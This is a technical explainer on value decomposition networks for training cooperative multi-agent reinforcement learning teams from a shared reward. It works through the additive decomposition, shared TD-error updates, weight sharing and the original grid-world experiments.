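# Value decomposition networks (VDN): training cooperative agents from a shared reward without a global state

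## What problem does VDN address, and what does it mean to have no global state?

A value decomposition network (VDN) is a method for training a team of cooperating agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018) presented the method for teams that receive a single shared reward. VDN treats the value of the team's combined actions as a sum of terms, one per agent, where each term depends only on what that agent has seen and done. After training, each agent uses only its own term to choose its actions.

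Suppose five robots move parcels in a warehouse. Each has eight actions: move in one of four directions, wait, lift a parcel, set one down, or pass one to a neighbour. Each robot's camera covers a few squares of floor. Whenever a parcel reaches the loading bay, all five robots receive one point, but no robot learns whether it helped. They have to work out from that shared score who should fetch parcels and who should keep clear of the aisle.

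### The formal model

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents, each with its own set of actions; one action from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
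- a set of global states $s$, each a full description of the environment at one moment (in the warehouse, the position of every robot and parcel);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state after a joint action;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which returns one number for the whole team, the team reward;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
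- a horizon (the number of steps in the task), or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

No agent observes the state $s$. Agent $i$'s policy maps its history $h_i$, everything it has observed and done so far, to an action. The history lets a robot use what it saw earlier, such as a parcel that was behind it two steps ago. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory. The joint action value is the expected discounted team reward when the agents, with joint history $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$, take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then follow their policies. $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the learner's estimate of this value.

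These problems are hard even for a planner that knows the whole model. Suppose each robot could receive only two different observations and the task lasted four steps. A robot might then face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories. A deterministic policy picks one of eight actions for each history, so there are $8^{15}$ policies per robot, about 35 trillion, and about $5 \times 10^{67}$ for the team. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. With a single decision maker who sees the whole state, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the system. Practical methods try to learn good policies from experience instead of finding optimal ones.

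### Q-learning, with and without memory

VDN builds on Q-learning, a method for one agent. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) \right]$$

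The expression in square brackets is the target, a slightly better informed estimate, where $b$ ranges over the actions available to the agent at $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, and the target minus the old estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best value at the next state is 3, the target is 3.7 and the TD error is 1.7. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random action to explore.

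A table of estimates cannot be used when the input is a camera image, so deep Q-networks (DQN) replace it with a neural network trained to reduce the squared TD error. This training can easily become unstable, so DQN adds a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past steps, and the learner trains on random samples from it. The target network is an older copy of the main network that the learner refreshes at intervals. It supplies the value of the next state, so that the target does not shift with every update.

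The deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) is designed for an agent that sees only part of the state. It adds a recurrent layer, whose memory carries a summary of the history $h$ from one step to the next, so the network estimates $Q(h,a)$ instead of $Q(s,a)$. Its buffer has to store sequences of steps, because the network must process them in order for the memory to be correct.

### Separate learners

The simplest way to train the five robots is independent Q-learning, in which each robot has its own Q-learner and treats the other four as part of the environment. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished learners of this kind, which ignore their teammates, from learners that estimate the value of joint actions. Robot $i$ keeps estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ and updates them by the rule above, with the team reward as $r$.

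The shared reward $r$ can mislead a robot that learns on its own. Suppose robot 1 drives into a shelf just as robot 4, out of its view, delivers a parcel. Robot 1 then credits the point to driving into shelves. Sunehag and colleagues call rewards that come from a teammate's unobserved behaviour "spurious". If the teammates always behaved in the same way, such coincidences would average out, and robot 1 would face an ordinary but noisy one-agent problem. But the teammates are learning too, and robot 1's estimates average over whatever they did during training, so a value that was right while robot 4 was clumsy is wrong once robot 4 is competent. According to Amato, it is still an open question under what conditions independent Q-learning converges, and to what.

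Robots with correct value estimates may still fail to coordinate. Two robots that meet in an aisle pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Each robot's estimates for left and right are equal, so they don't indicate which side the other will take. Replay buffers also make coordination harder, because robots that sample separately from their buffers learn from different episodes and their policies stop matching. Some early work with deep networks disabled the buffer for this reason.

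Independent Q-learning can still perform well, as Amato notes, and researchers have found several ways to improve it. Hysteretic Q-learning, for instance, uses a smaller learning rate when the TD error is negative, because a disappointing result may come from a teammate's random exploration rather than the agent's own action. This optimism is a weakness when the environment is also random, because an independent learner cannot tell whether a disappointing result came from chance or from a teammate's exploration. The confusion can cause failure even on very small problems. Sunehag and colleagues cite Claus and Boutilier's finding that independent Q-learners fail on a game with two agents, three actions each and no state.

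### One joint learner

The opposite approach is to treat the team as a single agent, with one learner that receives every observation and chooses every action. This learner has no teammates whose behaviour could change without its knowledge. The approach also solves the aisle problem, because a single maximisation chooses both robots' moves.

Treating the team as a single agent makes the number of actions grow exponentially with the number of robots. Five robots with eight actions each have $8^5 = 32{,}768$ joint actions, and a sixth robot raises the number to 262,144. An ordinary Q-network needs an output for each joint action, and every update requires finding the maximum over all of them. *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) lists this growth first among the obstacles to using single-agent methods on teams. The robots also need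 a fast and reliable link while they work, since each one's action depends on what the others see.

A single controller can avoid weighing every combination of actions by choosing the parts of its action in sequence. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, does this while controlling all its units as one agent. In the warehouse, choosing robot by robot would mean weighing 5 × 8 = 40 options instead of 32,768. Each choice would depend on the ones before it, so the robots would still need the link between them.

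Sunehag and colleagues found that joint learners failed consistently even on fairly simple tasks with only two agents, where the number of joint actions is modest, so size is not the only difficulty. On several tasks one agent did all the work and the other was, in their word, "lazy". This can happen, for example, when two football teammates learn from goals alone and one happens to become the better scorer. A shot by the weaker player then brings in fewer goals on average than leaving the ball to the partner, so training pushes the weaker player towards not shooting, and a player who never shoots never improves. The team gets stuck because any small change in the passive player's behaviour lowers the score before it could raise it.

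### Three meanings of "no global state"

VDN falls between these two approaches. The agents may share information while they learn, but afterwards each acts on its own history. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, and it suits teams that can train in a simulator or laboratory before they are deployed. Amato notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term. It doesn't specify what information training may use, so "without a global state" can describe quite different arrangements.

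| Who lacks the global state | What learning can draw on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, when they act | All agents' observations and actions, the team reward, and the state | QMIX |
| The agents and the trainer | All agents' observations and actions, and the team reward | VDN |
| Everyone, and no party sees another agent's observations | For each agent separately, its own observations and actions, and the team reward | Independent Q-learning |

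QMIX, a successor to VDN, replaces the sum with a small network whose weights it computes from the state $s$, so its training loss contains $s$. VDN's loss contains only histories, actions, observations and the team reward. VDN can therefore train the robots when someone can collect their five camera feeds but has no map of where everything is.

The global state $s$ can include things that no robot observes, such as a parcel in an aisle that none of them has visited, so the five camera feeds together are not a global state. In some tasks the combined observations do determine the state exactly, which may be one reason the two get confused. Another is that some papers, as Amato points out, write "state" when they mean the joint observations or histories.

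VDN needs a central trainer because computing its TD error requires combining a number from every agent. It therefore does not cover the case in which no party sees more than its own observations. Training without a central trainer would need some replacement for this step. Even parameter sharing, the common practice of training one network for all agents, counts as central training, since every agent's experience updates the same weights.

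### Earlier sums of local values

The idea of adding up local values is older than VDN. *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) considers networks such as power grids and traffic systems, where each node senses, acts and receives reward locally. Each node passes its current value estimate to its neighbours, and so learns to predict a weighted sum of all nodes' future rewards. In Q-decomposition (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), several subagents each learn action values for their own reward function, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the largest total value. As Sunehag and colleagues observe, both methods learn from individual rewards. These are not available in the warehouse, where the agents receive only a shared score.

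Coordination graphs came closer. In 2002 Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, approximated the team's value by a sum of local functions, each of which may depend on the actions of a few agents. The graph has an edge between any two agents that must choose together. In their example four agents form a ring, with the total

$$Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

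Agent 4 finds its best action for every pair of actions by agents 2 and 3, passes on the resulting table of values and drops out. The other agents do the same one by one, and a second round of messages in the reverse order sets each agent's action. With eight actions per agent, no table has more than 64 entries, whereas a full search would check 4,096 joint actions.

Sunehag and colleagues also count coordination graphs among the methods that rely on individual rewards. This is accurate for the model Kok and Vlassis use, in which the global reward is the sum of rewards that the agents receive separately. It is less accurate for Guestrin and colleagues, whose version of Q-learning already trains all the local functions on one shared TD error computed from the total reward. However, they did not test that version and used a different algorithm in their experiments. Their version also requires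 more than the warehouse provides. A designer has to specify in advance which agents and state variables each function covers, and the agents have to observe those variables and exchange messages before they act.

VDN represents the team's joint action value as a sum of one term per agent. It learns these terms from the team reward alone, under partial observation, and the designer does not have to specify which agents depend on each other. A recurrent network computes each term from only that agent's history and action. This corresponds to a coordination graph with no edges, because no term depends on a teammate's action. Each agent can therefore find its part of the joint action that maximises the sum by maximising its own term, without exchanging messages.

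## How does VDN train separate agents from one shared reward?

VDN gives each agent its own Q-network and trains all the networks together on the error of their sum. For $n$ agents it assumes that

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

$Q_i$ is agent $i$'s utility. In the warehouse, robot 3's network takes in what robot 3 has seen and done, and outputs eight utilities, one for each action it could take next. The mixer is the function that combines the utilities into $Q_{tot}$, and in VDN it is plain addition with no parameters. CleanMARL's *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* documents an open-source implementation that has only the individual networks and adds their outputs to get $Q_{tot}$.

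The learner treats this total as DRQN treats its single Q-value. It draws a step from the replay buffer, consisting of the joint history $\mathbf{h}$, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the team reward $r$ and the next joint history $\mathbf{h}'$, and reduces the squared TD error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(y - \sum_{i} Q_i^{\theta}(h_i, a_i)\Big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \sum_{i} \max_{b} Q_i^{\theta^-}(h_i', b)$$

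Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $\theta^-$ for the older weights in the target networks, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over samples from the buffer.

The loss contains no individual rewards and constrains only the sum of the agents' utilities. If all of robot 1's utilities rose by 5 and all of robot 2's fell by 5, the loss and both robots' choices would stay the same. Amato calls $Q_i$ a utility rather than a value because it does not estimate any particular expected return.

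### Maximising the sum

The target $y$ needs the value of the best joint action at the next step. VDN finds it by adding up each agent's own maximum, which is valid for the following reason:

- For any joint action, no term exceeds its agent's maximum, so $\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) \le \sum_i \max_b Q_i(h_i, b)$.
- If every agent takes its own best action, every term equals its maximum, so the sum reaches that bound.

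The maximum of the sum therefore equals the sum of the maxima. This holds because each robot's action appears in only one term, so robot 1 can change its action without changing robot 2's utility.

It follows that the agents' separate best actions together form the best joint action under $Q_{tot}$. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big)$$

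Under IGM, robots that choose their actions separately make the same choice as a central controller using the same $Q_{tot}$. Even a badly trained VDN satisfies IGM, so the condition does not guarantee that $Q_{tot}$ ranks the joint actions correctly.

Adding the utilities satisfies IGM, but so do some other ways of combining them. For instance, tripling robot 1's utilities before adding them would leave every robot's best action unchanged. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), requires only that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when a utility rises.

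VDN needs much less computation to choose actions than a search over joint actions. The search compares $|A_1| \times \dots \times |A_n|$ values, where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to agent $i$, while VDN compares $|A_1| + \dots + |A_n|$. For the five robots, this means 40 utilities instead of 32,768 joint values, and for ten robots, 80 instead of more than a billion. VDN also lets all the robots choose at once, unlike a controller that chooses robot by robot.

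Because VDN adds the agents' utilities, the gap between a joint action's value and the best joint value is the sum of the agents' individual gaps, as *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives. If robot 1's utility is 3 for lifting a parcel and 1 for waiting, then waiting instead of lifting lowers $Q_{tot}$ by 2, whatever robot 2 does.

### One TD error for the whole team

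Write $\delta$ for the team's TD error, $y - \sum_j Q_j(h_j, a_j)$. The learner holds $y$ fixed during an update. Suppose each agent has its own weights $\theta_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error for one sampled step is

$$\frac{\partial\, \delta^2}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\,\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) = -2\,\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

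because the slope of a sum with respect to any of its terms is 1. Gradient descent then changes the weights by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

with the factor 2 absorbed into the learning rate $\alpha$. Every agent uses the same $\delta$. The other factor, the gradient of its own utility, depends only on its own network, history and action.

Each agent therefore contributes just two numbers per step to the shared calculation: the utility $q_i$ of the action it took, and the highest utility $m_i$ that its target network gives for the next step. The trainer combines them with the team reward,

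$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_i m_i - \sum_i q_i,$$

and hands $\delta$ back to everyone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that separate backward passes of this kind, one per agent, give the same gradients as a single pass through the team's loss.

Here is a complete update for two robots. Each robot uses a table of utilities instead of a network to keep the arithmetic simple, so the gradient is 1 for the entry in use and 0 for all others. The team reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

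| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the action taken ($q_i$) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Best target utility at the next step ($m_i$) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Change in utility ($\alpha\delta$) | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Utility after the update | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.34 |

The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 and the TD error is 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7, as in the earlier one-agent Q-learning example. The estimate in that example rose by 0.17, but the total here rises by 0.34 because each of the two entries rises by 0.17. The change in the total grows with the size of the team. With twenty robots and the same $\alpha$, the total would move by $2\delta$ and end as far above the target as it started below it.

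In this single update, both utilities rise by the same amount, even if robot 2 delivered the parcel and robot 1 did nothing. The robots start to receive different credit only over many steps, as each one's situation varies independently of the other's. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) states that an agent's share comes to depend on how well its own state and action predict the team's return. There is also an exact formula for that share, which belongs under what each term learns.

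### How the update differs from independent Q-learning

An independent Q-learner has a TD error of its own:

$$\delta_i = r + \gamma\, m_i - q_i$$

If the robots were trained independently, the numbers in the table would give robot 1 an error of 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 and robot 2 an error of 1 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. Each robot's utility would be trained to account for the whole team reward by itself, whereas VDN trains the sum of the utilities to account for it.

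Zhang and colleagues express the difference as one extra number. Agent $i$'s update under VDN is the independent update with a term added to its TD error:

$$\delta = \delta_i + \Big(\gamma \sum_{j \ne i} m_j - \sum_{j \ne i} q_j\Big)$$

For robot 1, the extra term is 0.9 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.3, which raises its 1.4 to the shared 1.7. For robot 2, it is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.4, which also brings the total to 1.7. The term is the change in the teammates' estimated value during the step, with the value at the next step discounted.

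In the earlier example, robot 1 drives into a shelf just as robot 4 delivers a parcel. Suppose the episode ends with the delivery, robot 4's utility for setting the parcel down is already 1, and all other utilities are 0. If robot 1 learns independently, its TD error is 1 − 0 = 1, so its utility for driving into shelves goes up. Under VDN, robot 4's utility already brings the sum of utilities to 1, which matches the reward, so the TD error is 1 − 1 = 0 and no utility changes.

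A teammate's random exploration also disrupts learning less. If robot 4 waits at the bay until the episode ends, the team earns nothing, but the sum now includes robot 4's utility of 0 for waiting. The TD error is again 0, so robot 1's utility isn't lowered for the missing point. This works only if robot 4's utilities are roughly right. Early in training, when all utilities are near 0, a delivery by robot 4 also raises robot 1's utility for hitting the shelf, and only later collisions without a delivery bring it back down.

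*Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) also describes VDN as a method in which every agent replaces its own TD error with a joint one. But it defines the joint error as the sum of the individual errors, which in the example would be 1.4 + 1.3 = 2.7 instead of 1.7. The results differ because the paper's joint reward counts the team reward once per agent, which multiplies the true values by $n$ but doesn't change the best actions.

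### The training loop

Amato sets out the algorithm for a task with a fixed number of steps. It runs as follows:

1. **Set up.** Each agent receives a recurrent Q-network with random weights and a target network with the same weights. The replay buffer starts empty.
2. **Act.** At each step, every agent's network updates its memory with the agent's latest action and observation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest utility, and with a small probability $\epsilon$ takes a random one.
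3. **Store.** The learner saves all agents' actions and observations, together with the team reward, as one episode. Once the buffer is full, new episodes replace old ones.
4. **Replay.** After each episode the learner draws a stored one, or a batch of them. It clears the networks' memories and runs the networks through the episode from the first step.
5. **Sum and update.** At each step of the replay the learner adds up the utilities, computes the target and $\delta$, and adjusts every agent's weights.
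6. **Copy.** Every $C$ episodes, where $C$ is a number the designer picks, the learner copies the current weights into the target networks.

This loop differs from independent learning partly in its buffer. In the pseudocode for independent Q-learning in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent has its own buffer and samples from it separately. VDN's agents can't sample separately, because $\delta$ combines numbers that must come from the same moment. They therefore all learn from the same episodes, which removes one cause of mismatched policies among independent learners.

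At the last step of an episode, the target is just $r$ because there is no next step to value. Replaying whole episodes is slow when they are long. CleanMARL's recurrent version instead stores sequences of ten steps by default. The first seven steps only rebuild the network's memory, and the last three train the network. CleanMARL also records which actions will be available at the next step. Otherwise, the maximum in the target might fall on an action that the agent cannot take, such as setting down a parcel when it carries none. VDN only works with discrete actions because it has to compare every action's utility.

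When training ends, the mixer has no further use, and each robot keeps only its own network.

### The original network

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in small grid worlds where an agent sees a window of five by five squares in three colour channels, or 75 numbers. Their network is small as well. It has three layers of 32 units each:

- A linear layer reads the observation. They left out the convolutional layers usual for images, since an agent that always sees the world from its own position gains nothing from them.
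- A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a kind of recurrent layer that learns what to keep and what to forget, carries the history forward.
- A dueling layer produces one number for how good the situation is and one for the advantage of each action, and adds them to give the utilities. Experience with any one action improves the first number, which helps the estimates for all the others.

Sunehag and colleagues also replaced the one-step target with a longer one. With one-step targets, each update carries the effect of a delivery reward back only one step, so a robot that lifted the parcel eight steps earlier is slow to learn that lifting it helped. A $k$-step target uses the next $k$ actual team rewards, followed by the target networks' estimate. An eligibility trace mixes targets of different lengths, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the longer ones receive. They used $\lambda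 = 0.9$ over 8 steps. In the standard form of the method, this gives the one-step target a weight of 0.1, the two-step target 0.09, and so on, with the remaining 0.48 going to the eight-step target. The learner also passed gradients back through the LSTM for 8 steps.

They updated the weights using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and started with a learning rate of 0.0001. Tuning this rate further for each type of agent made no dramatic difference. Amato considers the dueling layer separate from the main idea, and VDN works without it.

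### One network for all agents

Agents with the same actions and the same kind of observation can share a single network. Each agent still feeds in its own history and keeps its own memory state, but all of them use the same weights $\theta$. The update then adds up the agents' gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The five robots then share one set of weights instead of learning five, so whatever one robot learns about lifting parcels is immediately available to the others.

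Sharing also gives the team a symmetry that Sunehag and colleagues call agent invariance. A joint policy $\pi$ is agent invariant if, for every permutation $p$ of the agents,

$$\pi(p(\mathbf{h})) = p(\pi(\mathbf{h})).$$

If two robots swapped histories, they would swap actions. This property was introduced as a remedy for the lazy agent. A robot can't settle into doing nothing while its teammate does all the work, because in the teammate's situation it would act exactly as the teammate does.

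The same symmetry is a problem when the agents should behave differently. Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide, so one has to back out. If both have seen the same things from their own side, a shared network makes them both reverse or both stay put. Sunehag and colleagues therefore added a role label to every observation, a string of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the agent. In the team of five, robot 2's label would be 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The network can then learn that robot 2 gives way to robot 1. This makes the agents only conditionally invariant, meaning they would behave identically if they had the same label. CleanMARL's version includes these labels by default.

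### When the sum is exact

Two conditions together make the team's true value a sum of this form. The first is that the reward splits into parts that each depend on one agent's history and action:

$$R = \sum_i r_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The second is that no agent affects another's future. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines this as transition independence, for tasks in which the agents' observations together make up the state. If $z_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation and $z_i'$ its next one, then

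$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \prod_i P_i(z_i' \mid z_i, a_i).$$

The exact sum follows in two steps. An expected total is the total of the expectations, so the first condition gives

$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(h_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \,\Big|\, \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}\Big],$$

where $t$ counts steps from the present and every agent follows its own policy after the first action. Each expectation concerns only what agent $i$ will see and do. By the second condition this depends on $h_i$, $a_i$ and agent $i$'s own policy, and the teammates' histories and actions drop out. What remains is one function of $h_i$ and $a_i$ per agent.

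Splitting the reward among agents is not enough without the second condition. *Locality Matters* (2021) points out that a split always exists, since one can assign the whole reward to agent 1 and nothing to the others. The value then divides into one part per agent, but each part may still depend on the full state and everyone's actions. The same is true in Sunehag and colleagues' example for VDN, where two agents' rewards add up and the value splits into two parts, each a function of the full state and both actions. They argue that agent 1's part should depend more strongly on what agent 1 sees and does, and that its LSTM can make up for some of what it does not currently see. This argument makes the approximation plausible but does not prove that it holds.

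The warehouse would meet both conditions if each robot worked in a sealed room with its own parcels and loading bay. The robots would have nothing to coordinate, and the only difficulty would be working out from the shared score how many points each one earned. If the robots share a floor, robot 1 can park in the aisle and delay robot 2's delivery. The points can still be split by parcel, but robot 2's future rewards depend on what robot 1 does. If a crate takes two robots to lift, the reward can't be split into a separate part for each robot either.

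In tasks like these the sum is an approximation, but as Amato notes, it can still lead to the right behaviour because the agents only need the best action to have the highest value. In the Climb Game, a small two-agent game in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), VDN's best-performing run gave the highest total to the right joint action, although it gave inaccurate values to other joint actions.

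## What did the first experiments show?

Sunehag and colleagues, then at DeepMind, first tested VDN in 2017 on three two-player games. In these games, the sum of the players' individual values only approximates the team's value, because the players can get in each other's way or clear a path for each other. The experiments therefore tested whether agents can learn from an approximate sum, and whether they do better this way than as separate learners or as one joint learner.

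### Three games on a small grid

The games resemble the grid worlds that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, but the players see much less. Players in the earlier games saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, 336 squares in all. Sunehag and colleagues cut this to 4 ahead and 2 to each side, or 25 squares. The maps are symmetrical, so many places look alike in such a small view, and a player has to remember how it got there. Each player has eight actions: step in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam that only lights up squares.

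In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of the map, and each has to reach a goal at the far end. The team scores 1 point whenever a player reaches its goal, and the game resets once both have arrived. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to leave it to let the other pass.

In Fetch, both players start on the same side of the map and collect items from the other side. The team scores 3 points when a player picks up an item and 5 when that player brings it back to the drop point. Neither player can pick up the next item until then. Suppose the crossing takes 10 steps. One player working alone earns 8 points every 20 steps, while two players can earn 8 points every 10 steps if one reaches the pick-up point just as the other gets back.

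In Checkers, a wall of lemons stands between the players and some apples. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon. The other earns or loses only 1. The game resets when all the apples are gone. Suppose one lemon blocks the way to one apple. If the same player eats both, their points cancel and the team gains nothing. If the 1-point player eats the lemon and leaves the apple to its teammate, the team gains 10 − 1 = 9 points.

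Sunehag and colleagues ran Switch and Fetch on three maps each: an open floor, a map with one corridor and a map with two. With Checkers, this made seven tasks.

### Nine ways to build the team

They compared nine architectures, adding features to VDN one at a time so that the effect of each would be visible.

| Architecture | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent learners | Each player has its own network and learns from the team reward |
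| VDN | The learner adds the two players' utilities and trains on the error of the sum |
| VDN with shared weights | Both players use one network |
| VDN with shared weights and role labels | The network also receives a label for the player it is controlling |
| The same, with a low-level channel | Each player also receives its teammate's processed observation, before the memory layer |
| The same, with a high-level channel | Each player instead receives the output of its teammate's memory layer |
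| The same, with both channels | Each player receives both signals |
| Combinatorial central controller | One network sees both observations and values each of the 8 × 8 = 64 joint actions |
| Central controller with a sum | One network sees both observations but gives each player its own utilities, which the learner adds |

Weight sharing, labels and channels can all be used without summing the agents' values, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) treats sharing and communication as separate from VDN's main contribution. The second row is therefore the test of VDN itself.

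There were 630 runs, ten for each architecture on each task. The runs differed in the players' starting positions and the networks' initial weights. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. Each training episode lasted 5,000 steps, and the game restarted whenever the players finished it.

Sunehag and colleagues measured performance by the area under the learning curve, which favours teams that learn early, and by the average score over the last 5,000 episodes, which measures how well teams play in the end. They divided each final score by that of the best architecture on the same task, so a score of 1 marks the best of the nine architectures, whose play could still be far from optimal.

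### The sum beat both alternatives

VDN clearly outperformed both the independent learners and the combinatorial controller, with or without the extra features. The central controller with a sum did much better than those two, but clearly worse than the teams in which each player had its own utility network.

The two central controllers both receive both players' observations, but they differ in how they represent the value of a joint action. The combinatorial controller has to learn 64 values for each situation, and what it learns about one joint action need not carry over to another. The controller with a sum needs only 16 utilities, each of which contributes to eight joint actions. For example, raising player 1's utility for stepping forward raises the value of all eight joint actions in which player 1 steps forward. The large gap between the two controllers' results suggests that the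 sum itself made learning easier.

It is less clear why the controller with a sum did worse than ordinary VDN. Sunehag and colleagues argue that a utility is easier to learn when it depends on only one player's observations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the teams with channels also used both players' observations and still beat this controller. The way the network is divided between the players probably matters too.

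Central control can work, despite the combinatorial controller's poor result. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025) trained a controller that, like AlphaStar, chooses actions for one agent at a time. Its input includes the actions it has already assigned in the current step, and it receives the reward only after the last assignment, when all the agents move together. This moves the combinations of actions from the network's output to its input, where deep networks handle large numbers of them better. They report that the controller coordinated its agents successfully in several environments, including a version of Switch.

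### Where the additions helped and hurt

Adding the utilities did not always prevent the lazy agent problem, in which one player leaves all the work to the other. The problem still occurred in Fetch with one corridor when VDN's players had separate networks. The map probably encourages this, because a player that explores the only corridor blocks a teammate carrying an item and lowers the team's score. The shared TD error then lowers the utility of entering the corridor, even though the team would do better if both players learned to use it.

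The team with shared weights and role labels learned this task perfectly, which supports weight sharing as a cure for laziness. But sharing does not suit every team. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) instead keeps a separate network for each agent and tries to detect lazy agents by estimating whether their observations have a causal relation to the team reward.

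Role labels helped in Switch, especially with one corridor, where one player has to give way to the other.

In Checkers, sharing weights made learning harder because the sensitive player's rewards are ten times as large as the other player's. Suppose a player is about to eat an apple, its teammate's utility is 0 and no further reward follows. The correct utility is 10 for the sensitive player and 1 for the other. A shared network that cannot distinguish the players, and is trained on both cases equally often, minimises its squared error by predicting 5.5 for both. For a lemon it predicts −5.5 instead of −10 or −1. The less sensitive player would then avoid the lemons it ought to clear. Role labels can separate the two cases, but the same weights still have to produce values on both scales.

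The channels also had a drawback, because each player had to learn from a larger input. They were very useful in Checkers, which Sunehag and colleagues had designed so that players would need them. A player that can see only 25 squares may not know where its teammate is or what stands in its way, and the teammate's observation can provide this information.

Agents learned faster with the low-level channel than with the high-level one. The low-level channel joins the two players' signals after the first layer of the network, so each player's memory layer can build up a history from both players' observations. The high-level channel joins them only after each memory layer has processed its own player's observations.

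The channels also change how the networks train. In plain VDN with separate networks, gradients from player 1's utility reach only player 1's network. With a channel, player 1's utility depends partly on signals from player 2's network, so training also adjusts player 2's network to make those signals useful to player 1. These gradients pass through player 2's memory layer and first layer with the high-level channel, but only through the first layer with the low-level channel. Both channels also require the players to exchange signals during play, which plain VDN does not.

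### How the utilities divided the rewards in Fetch

Sunehag and colleagues also plotted each player's utility, the total utility, and the rewards over the course of a Fetch game played by a trained VDN team with shared weights. They marked which player had earned each reward to make the plot easier to read, but the network had learned only from the team's shared reward.

The total rose before each reward and dropped shortly afterwards. An accurate value should do this, because discounting makes a reward count for more as it gets closer. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a 5-point return contributes $5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 2.95$ to the value when it is five steps away and 4.5 when it is one step away. Once the team has received the points, that contribution disappears.

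Each player's utility generally followed that player's own rewards. At one point, player 2 was about to drop off an item, and its utility rose sharply while player 1's stayed relatively flat. Independent learners would find it hard to separate the rewards this way, because they receive spurious rewards from pick-ups and returns they cannot see.

The plot covers only one game, so it illustrates how VDN divides credit but does not measure how reliably it does so. The timing of the rises is more informative than the height of the curves. Training constrains only the sum of the curves, so a higher curve for player 2 would not mean that player 2 was going to earn more points.

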